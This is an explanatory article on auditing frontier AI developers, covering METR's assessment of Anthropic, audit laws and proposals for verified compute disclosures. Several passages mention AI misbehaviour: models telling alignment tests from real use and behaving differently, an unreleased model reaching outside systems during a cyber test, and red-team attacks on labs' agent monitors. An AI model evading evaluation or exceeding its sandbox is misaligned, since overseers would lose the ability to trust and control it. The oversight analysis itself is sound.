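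A later review was more critical. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, the risk that models will speed up the development of more powerful models. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

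METR could make these objections to the evidence and the argument without proving that the models were dangerous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarized, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but a member of the public could not have checked it.

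In August 2026, OpenAI decided to rewrite its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* had introduced safety cases. These should make OpenAI's reasoning easier to check if outsiders can read them. Otherwise, only OpenAI would judge the cases it writes.

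### The parts of an audit

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against its records and then publish an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on secure access to non-public information.

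**Scope** is what the auditors examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends covering the whole organization, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from auditing models to auditing companies in an interview. An audit limited to released products would have missed the unreleased model that led OpenAI to pause a large training run in August.

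Access determines which claims auditors can check. With access to only the model, they can measure its abilities and attack its safeguards. They need documents to learn the company's rules, and usually have to talk to staff to find out whether people follow them. Access to live systems can reveal the most. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, did it at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

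**Independence** depends on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who can end their work. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company is less independent than one who does not, even if the company pays neither of them.

**Publication** covers what the public learns. A company will normally want to remove secrets, and some removals are justified, since a full account of its defenses would help an attacker. METR's usual terms let the developer redact private information, but METR can also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

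Audits can differ so much on these points that knowing a company was audited tells a reader little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and they recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous and would hold up even against a company trying to deceive the auditors. Rozenshtein and Brundage describe AAL-4 as good enough for a treaty.

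Developers could deceive auditors, a risk that has been called the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. An AI developer could likewise give auditors a safer version of its model than the one its staff use. METR said the methods in its own 2025 review would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

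### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR conducted the most thorough outside assessment of a frontier developer so far between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The assessment took eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

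The team saw far more than any public document contains. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area of work, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined index of test scores:

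| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Best estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than those of other companies. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of this number. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

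METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Someone with only perfect records of Anthropic's chips would have seen no increase to match the doubling in the pace of progress. The evidence for the acceleration came from test scores for unreleased models and interviews with the people who built them.

### The verdict on the August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

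In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

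This case is a useful test of what an audit can add because nothing in the public sentence was false. A law against misleading statements might never have caught it, but a reviewer who had both versions could see that the public wording left out most of the doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra went further and judged that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed. Anthropic had said in a securities filing at the start of November that it might meet the threshold imminently. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met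 the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic had already signaled that the change was close, so METR's assessment may not have prompted it, despite the timing. The assessment gave outsiders a way to judge the announcement that they would not otherwise have had.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any private information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and of the forecasts. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

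The missing bottleneck analysis is a particular problem because the acceleration matters much less if progress is about to run into an obstacle. Mowshowitz notes that METR reported no such obstacle, but the supporting analysis stayed private. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment on a point where experts with the full data were unsure.

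Anthropic also withdrew part of the original plan midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was a check of how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. An auditor who is present by invitation can complain about such a withdrawal but can't insist that the work continue, and METR acknowledges that even complaining about redactions could affect its future access to companies.

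The company deserves some credit for letting METR in, and its reason for the redactions has some merit. A published account of how to make AI research go twice as fast would be valuable to every competitor, including careless ones. But that would not justify keeping the evidence from a government. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full assessment, and he supports a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

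An earlier METR project suggests that how much companies redact depends heavily on the subject. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies may be fairly open about whether their agents could go rogue but much more guarded about how quickly they are improving their models.

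### Who has to be audited

Very few developers are under any legal duty to hire an auditor. Audits have been among the first things to go when legislators negotiate over these laws:

| Rule | Duty to have an independent audit |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None. An earlier version had an audit duty, which legislators dropped before passing the bill |
| New York, RAISE Act | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 |
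| White House Accord | Six companies have agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, but the accord is voluntary |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach of SB 53 to the 2025 California policy report. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. California has put more effort into the trust than into the verification. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, say the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate companies' claims. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal in California, but because the law has no audit duty, the state may have to wait for an employee or an accident to reveal them.

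The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a national audit requirement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, but it set no dates for its four commitments. In December the administration published a schedule, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor, and announced a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

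Stan points out that the auditors don't have to finish by any particular date. A company could sign a contract on December 30 with an auditor of its own choosing, let it look at very little, and still meet the deadline.

The accord also has no trigger, so it covers only the companies that signed. A new developer with a very large cluster would have no commitment to hire an auditor. The accord includes Nvidia, best known as a chip maker, but leaves unclear how much an audit of Nvidia's models would have in common with an audit of OpenAI's. The Illinois law instead uses training compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, so it will cover new developers as they grow.

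The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, which avoids the problem of companies choosing their own auditors but makes the Office's staff shortage more serious.

### Weak tests

Even a well-placed auditor may lack adequate tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as models improved. METR had the same problem at Anthropic, where models were approaching the maximum score on many tests. Near the maximum, a much better model gets almost the same score as its predecessor, so an estimate of acceleration based on scores can be too low.

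Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, published by METR in the same month, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether a model behaves well and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Auditors can therefore get a misleading result, as in the Volkswagen case, even when the developer is entirely honest.

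Auditors can respond by looking for misbehavior in records of real use, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts for break-ins, or by attacking the company's defenses directly. They can also give less weight to test scores and more to whether the company would notice and contain a badly behaved model. All of these require more access and time than running a test.

### Lenient auditors

Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, and auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Developers could also shop around for an auditor that suited them. METR avoids part of this problem by not charging for assessments like the one at Anthropic. It depends on donors instead, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months.

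Donations are unlikely to pay for yearly audits of every large developer. Most of the alternatives resemble rules for financial auditors. They include qualifications for auditors, limits on auditors moving to the companies they audit, and the pooled fees and random assignment that Anthropic has suggested. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It is a little odd for a company to help choose the standards for its own auditors, but a published standard would at least make a poor audit easier to recognize.

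A legal right of access would probably help more than any of these rules. METR has no financial reason to please Anthropic and still could not finish the compute check. If the law had required that check, the company could not have withdrawn it.

### Secrets

Developers have a serious objection to letting auditors in, because every additional person who knows a secret can leak it. METR described its precautions against leaks in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

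Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. An organization that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, and it probably cannot spend as much on security as the developers can.

Auditors could work on the company's premises and machines and take nothing away, roughly as inspectors do at classified sites. This protects the company's secrets better but makes the auditors easier to deceive, because they depend on the company's equipment. With current technology, it may be impossible both to protect secrets well and to guard well against deception.

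### Rationing the auditors

The Anthropic assessment gives a rough idea of how much staff time serious auditing takes. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, on one subject at one company. A company-wide audit might cover six subjects of similar difficulty: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research, security, and how the company makes decisions.

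- One company: 6 × 27.5 = 165 weeks of work, or about 3.5 people for a year of 47 working weeks
- The 12 developers behind Epoch AI's 2025 list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP: about 42 people
- 40 developers: about 140 people

This is more than three times the one year per developer used in the earlier examples. The estimate may be too high for a second audit, since the auditors would already know the company, and too low for a company that resists. Still, finding 42 qualified people does not sound impossible, even with developers competing to hire them. But a bad auditor may be worse than none if the public relies on the result.

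Growth in the number of developers is the bigger worry. If the projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 is right, and each developer still accounts for about three of them, as on Epoch AI's list, there will be around 70 developers, and they will need around 245 auditors. Revenue tests like Illinois's would reduce the number of auditors needed by exempting some developers.

Auditors could work faster by using AI, as METR did for its data analysis at Anthropic. AI would help most with logs and transcripts too numerous for any human team to read. But Anthropic, the company METR was assessing, provided the tokens for free. An auditor judging whether a developer's models can be trusted would want at least some of the analysis to come from a different developer's model or from a person.

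A compute trigger is most useful for deciding where to send auditors while they are scarce. Suppose 20 qualified people are available for the 12 developers. That is too few to audit all 12 fully, and spreading them evenly would give each company less than half the staff a full audit needs. A regulator could use compute to pick the four largest developers for full audits, which would take about 14 people. The remaining six could put about 35 person-weeks into each of the other eight companies, enough for one investigation on the scale of METR's and a short one like the three-week attacks on monitoring systems.

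Compute can't show which subject the regulator should investigate at those eight companies. To find out, the regulator would have to read their safety cases and look for the weakest part.

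## Compute records as a check on what developers report

Auditors can use compute records to test what a developer has told them. Companies have begun to make public claims about how they divide their compute. Heath reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety, and Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move some of its compute from research to inference. The public cannot check either claim. METR planned a check of this kind at Anthropic, but the company withdrew it before METR reached a conclusion.

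A compute allocation disclosure is a developer's report of how it divides its compute among uses such as research, safety work and serving customers. The United Nations brief on verification lists both the amount of compute and its allocation as things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify than the allocation.

### Why many rules need a complete count

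Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants frontier developers to publish these reports regularly and third-party auditors to verify them. The argument starts from how a company might break a rule meant to slow AI development. Whatever the rule forbids, the company could do it on chips that the auditor doesn't know about, or on known chips whose use the auditor has misunderstood. The auditor therefore has to establish two things:

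1. The company uses the compute that the auditor can see in the way it claims.
2. The company is not using any other compute.

Lifland thinks this holds even for rules that don't mention compute, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model internally. If the company has 900,000 H100-equivalents and the auditor finds no trace of the model in the logs for 850,000 of them, the company could still be running it on the other 50,000, which is enough for more than 6,000 eight-chip machines. A rule that requires approval before training has the same problem, because an unapproved run could be under way on a cluster the auditor doesn't know about.

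Rules about safeguards also depend on a complete count. If a company has to monitor its AI agents, the auditor needs to know that none are running unmonitored elsewhere. If the company doesn't set up the monitoring, the usual remedy is to make it stop some of its training, and the auditor would then have to verify that the training had stopped.

The argument is convincing when a developer claims that something did not happen, but it matters less for claims that something did. If a developer says that its filter blocked 300 attacks, an auditor can attack the filter again, and hidden chips elsewhere would not change the result. Much of a safety case consists of claims like this. Lifland applies the argument only to proposals for slowing AI development, excluding the extreme option of switching the chips off, and states medium confidence in the post.

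Lifland also wants a slowdown to cover small experiments. If a rule delays only large training runs, researchers can keep finding better training methods in the meantime. The company could apply these methods all at once when the delay ends, or someone could steal them. A full account of the company's compute would include these experiments, which a threshold for large runs would miss.

### From a job log to a published account

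Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the idea into a procedure:

1. **Log the work.** The company records every job in a database, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research, the entry also identifies the code and data, along with any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training.
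2. **Convert the chips to a common unit.** The company multiplies the hours on each type of chip by a conversion ratio, which gives a total in a unit such as H100-hours.
3. **Classify the uses.** AI systems and human reviewers decide which jobs count as capabilities work, meaning work that helps to make models more capable. The company then estimates how much compute was idle because chips were broken, held as spares or not yet in service.
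4. **Publish the result.** The company might do this every two weeks. It reports the share for each use, the methods and conversion ratios, the estimated error rate, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
5. **Verify it.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Much of this has to happen before publication, since the report includes the auditor's unresolved discrepancies.

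One sample entry in the log is a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The entry lists the training script, the dataset and the employee who owned the job. A cloud provider's bill might show the 96,000 hours but not the other details.

The conversion in step 2 can change the result noticeably. Suppose a company uses 100 million hours of a new chip for research and 100 million H100-hours to serve customers. Research is 71% of the total (250 ÷ 350) if the new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 67% (200 ÷ 300) if it counts as 2. Either ratio might be defensible, because a new chip can be much faster at some jobs than at others. Publishing the ratio lets outsiders redo the calculation.

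Dean and Larsen would choose the 30 projects at random, with larger projects more likely to be included. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities work, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share were 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. The sample would therefore usually catch large errors, provided that a reader can tell from a project's description what the project was for.

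Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California already requires of large developers, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with strong penalties. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure has a good reason to find out whether it is true. Liability would not stop executives willing to lie, or staff who hid their work from them.

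### A worked disclosure

Dean and Larsen give a sample disclosure for a company that is not trying to slow down, and another for one that has moved much of its compute away from capabilities work. The table applies the first set of shares to an invented total of 300 million H100-hours, roughly what 900,000 H100-equivalents provide in two weeks:

| Use | Share | H100-hours | Share after the shift |
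|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 192 million | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 57 million | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 6 million | 1% |
| Checking requests for misuse | 4% | 12 million | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 12 million | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 21 million | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 300 million | 100% |

The total for capabilities is 64% + 2% = 66%, or 198 million hours. The 2% counts toward capabilities because the company trains on some of what its models produce for customers. A caption in the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026), treats this 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares would then add up to only 98%.

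After the shift, capabilities work takes 20% of the compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

An auditor can compare the 300 million hours with records from outside the company. Suppose the cloud providers' bills confirm the total, but the jobs in the company's log add up to only 249 million hours. The company reports another 21 million as idle, which leaves 30 million unexplained. That is more than the sample company uses for misuse checks and non-capabilities research combined. The auditor could also check the idle figure against power use, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

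For a company that owns its chips, the auditor would have to work out total compute from chip makers' sales records, power bills and data center visits.

### The claimed error of 6%

Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even when a company had strong reasons to mislead them. This figure assumes measures beyond the basic auditing procedure, which they consider too easy to defeat to be used alone to verify a slowdown. The figure is a projection for a proposed system, not a measurement from real audits.

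Their one-line summary of the figure leaves open what the 6% is a share of, and the answer makes a large difference. Suppose a company reports that it is exactly at a 15% cap on capabilities work:

- If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be 15% + 6% = 21%.
- If the error is 6% of the reported capabilities figure, the true share could be 15% × 1.06 = 15.9%.

Even the larger error would be small enough to confirm a shift as big as the one in the sample, from 66% to 20%, but far too large to rule out a forbidden training run. In the example, 6% of all compute is 18 million H100-hours every two weeks, or 750,000 chip-days. A single training run using all of it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight weeks, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

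A regulator would therefore have to match the rule to the accuracy of the count. A cap on a company's share of capabilities work can work despite some error in the count if the regulator sets the cap slightly lower to allow for it. A ban on training runs above a certain size needs a count whose possible error is smaller than the runs it forbids.

### Why the count depends on access to the developer

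A disclosure can fail through concealment, when some compute is missing from the account, or through misclassification, when the compute is there but under the wrong heading. Outside records help mainly with concealment. To detect misclassification, an auditor needs to know what the developer was trying to do:

| Part of the disclosure | What outside records can test | What the auditor needs from the developer |
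|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Much of it, through chip sales and cloud bills | A list of every site and rental contract |
| Idle compute | Part of it, through power use | Repair and installation records |
| Serving customers | Part of it, through network traffic and revenue | Customer accounts, and evidence of whether their data feeds into training |
| Misuse checks | Very little | The code, and a list of the jobs it checks |
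| Capabilities or other research | Very little | Code, data, research plans and interviews with staff |

A project that trains a model to admit when it is unsure could make the model safer, because people would know when to check its answers. It could also make the model a better research assistant. The project would use the same chips, hours and power whichever of these was the goal. To classify it, the auditor would have to read the code, ask the researchers what they wanted to find out, and see whether the company later used the results in its main models.

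The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find this distinction very difficult, because the company knows much more about the work and because most research probably involves both safety and capabilities. Leicht is also skeptical. He grants that compute limits are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they would be fairly easy to game.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that auditors could use. They want it to meet three conditions: cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially, this should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but they prefer a narrower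 definition because it leaves companies free to use their remaining compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models.

They accept that the boundaries will be fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Suppose 13% of a company's compute clearly goes to capabilities work, another 5% is disputed, and the cap is 15%. The company is under the cap if the disputed work counts as safety research, but if it counts as capabilities work, the total is 18% and the company has to cut something. The easiest thing to cut might be the disputed project, even if it was useful for safety.

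Any rule for counting compute has to compromise on exemptions, because each one gives companies another opportunity to relabel work as exempt, but having none can penalize them for taking precautions. If misuse checks counted toward the cap, for instance, a company could free up compute for training by checking fewer requests. The rule also has to produce the same total for two companies that do the same work, or their disclosures will not be comparable. Whether to count failed runs and restarts is disputed for compute thresholds, but it is easier to settle here because a failed attempt to build a better model is still capabilities work.

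### Publishing the safety research

The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding some of these judgments by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could mostly check that the company had published the work, without deciding how to label it.

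However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models they sell. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more. It would start with about 5% of a company's compute and raise the share to perhaps 25% once this was working. The auditors would still need the full, unredacted records to decide which exceptions to allow.

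Replacing compute with another measurement doesn't remove the need for access either. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that companies could manipulate the score. Unless everyone relied on the companies' good faith, technically skilled auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets.

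Compute disclosures have to be frequent. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a company that has moved chips from research to customers can move them back, and that its progress could then speed up suddenly. A report every two weeks would reveal the change much sooner than an annual audit.

### Secrets, privacy and cost

Developers are reasonably concerned that disclosures would reveal their plans to competitors. A sudden rise in the share of compute used for research, for example, might suggest that a company was about to train a new model. But the published figures are much less revealing than the log behind them, which only the auditor would need to see. A company could also delay publishing its project descriptions, though outsiders' information would then be less up to date.

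Recent disclosures show that companies will share some sensitive figures when they see a reason to. OpenAI published the trend in its pretraining loss along with Pachocki's proposal. Anthropic responded with its own curve on December 4, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, notes that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. Competitors can tell from a loss curve how quickly a company's pretraining is improving, which seems at least as sensitive as the share of its chips that serve customers. However, Anthropic chose what to disclose in that article, and it would not have the same control over what an auditor examined.

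Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the AI company does not keep their requests or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen's log would record the number of tokens for these customers but no transcript, so an auditor could not read what the model had done for them. The AI Futures Project mentions devices that inspect network traffic directly as another way to audit compute, but warns that a careless version could expose users' private data.

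The cost is harder to estimate because no developer has published an audited disclosure of this kind. Companies already keep some of the necessary records to schedule jobs and bill customers, so most of the extra expense would probably come from classification and auditing. If an auditor spent half a day on each of the 30 sampled projects, the sample would take 15 working days every two weeks, which is the work of one and a half full-time auditors. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list would together need 18 auditors, compared with about 42 for the company-wide audits estimated earlier. The 18 auditors would check only the sample, so the full cost would be higher.

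### Compute held by others

A developer's log covers the chips it uses, but some of the work behind its models may happen elsewhere. The developer might pay a contractor to prepare training data, or use another company's model for its own research. Neither is improper in itself, but if the disclosure leaves such work out, the company's share of capabilities work will look smaller than it is. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies under a compute limit agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not using outside compute in this way, so that a company that did would be making a false statement as well as an omission.

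Auditors could also compare disclosures from different companies. If one developer reports buying a large amount of inference from another, the seller's records should show a customer buying about that much. This works only when the disclosure rule covers both companies. A rule for a few frontier developers would leave out many possible contractors, and a US rule would leave out most foreign ones.

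Within one country, people may be able to do most of the checking. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. It adds that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh enough. These methods are less reassuring between rival countries, because a government might help its own companies hide chips or punish staff who talked to foreign inspectors.

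International checks would therefore depend more on technology, much of which is unfinished. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. Without them, governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellite images to check that they stayed off. With better tools, the data centers could keep running permitted work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the US government to fund research on these tools and commission a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation.
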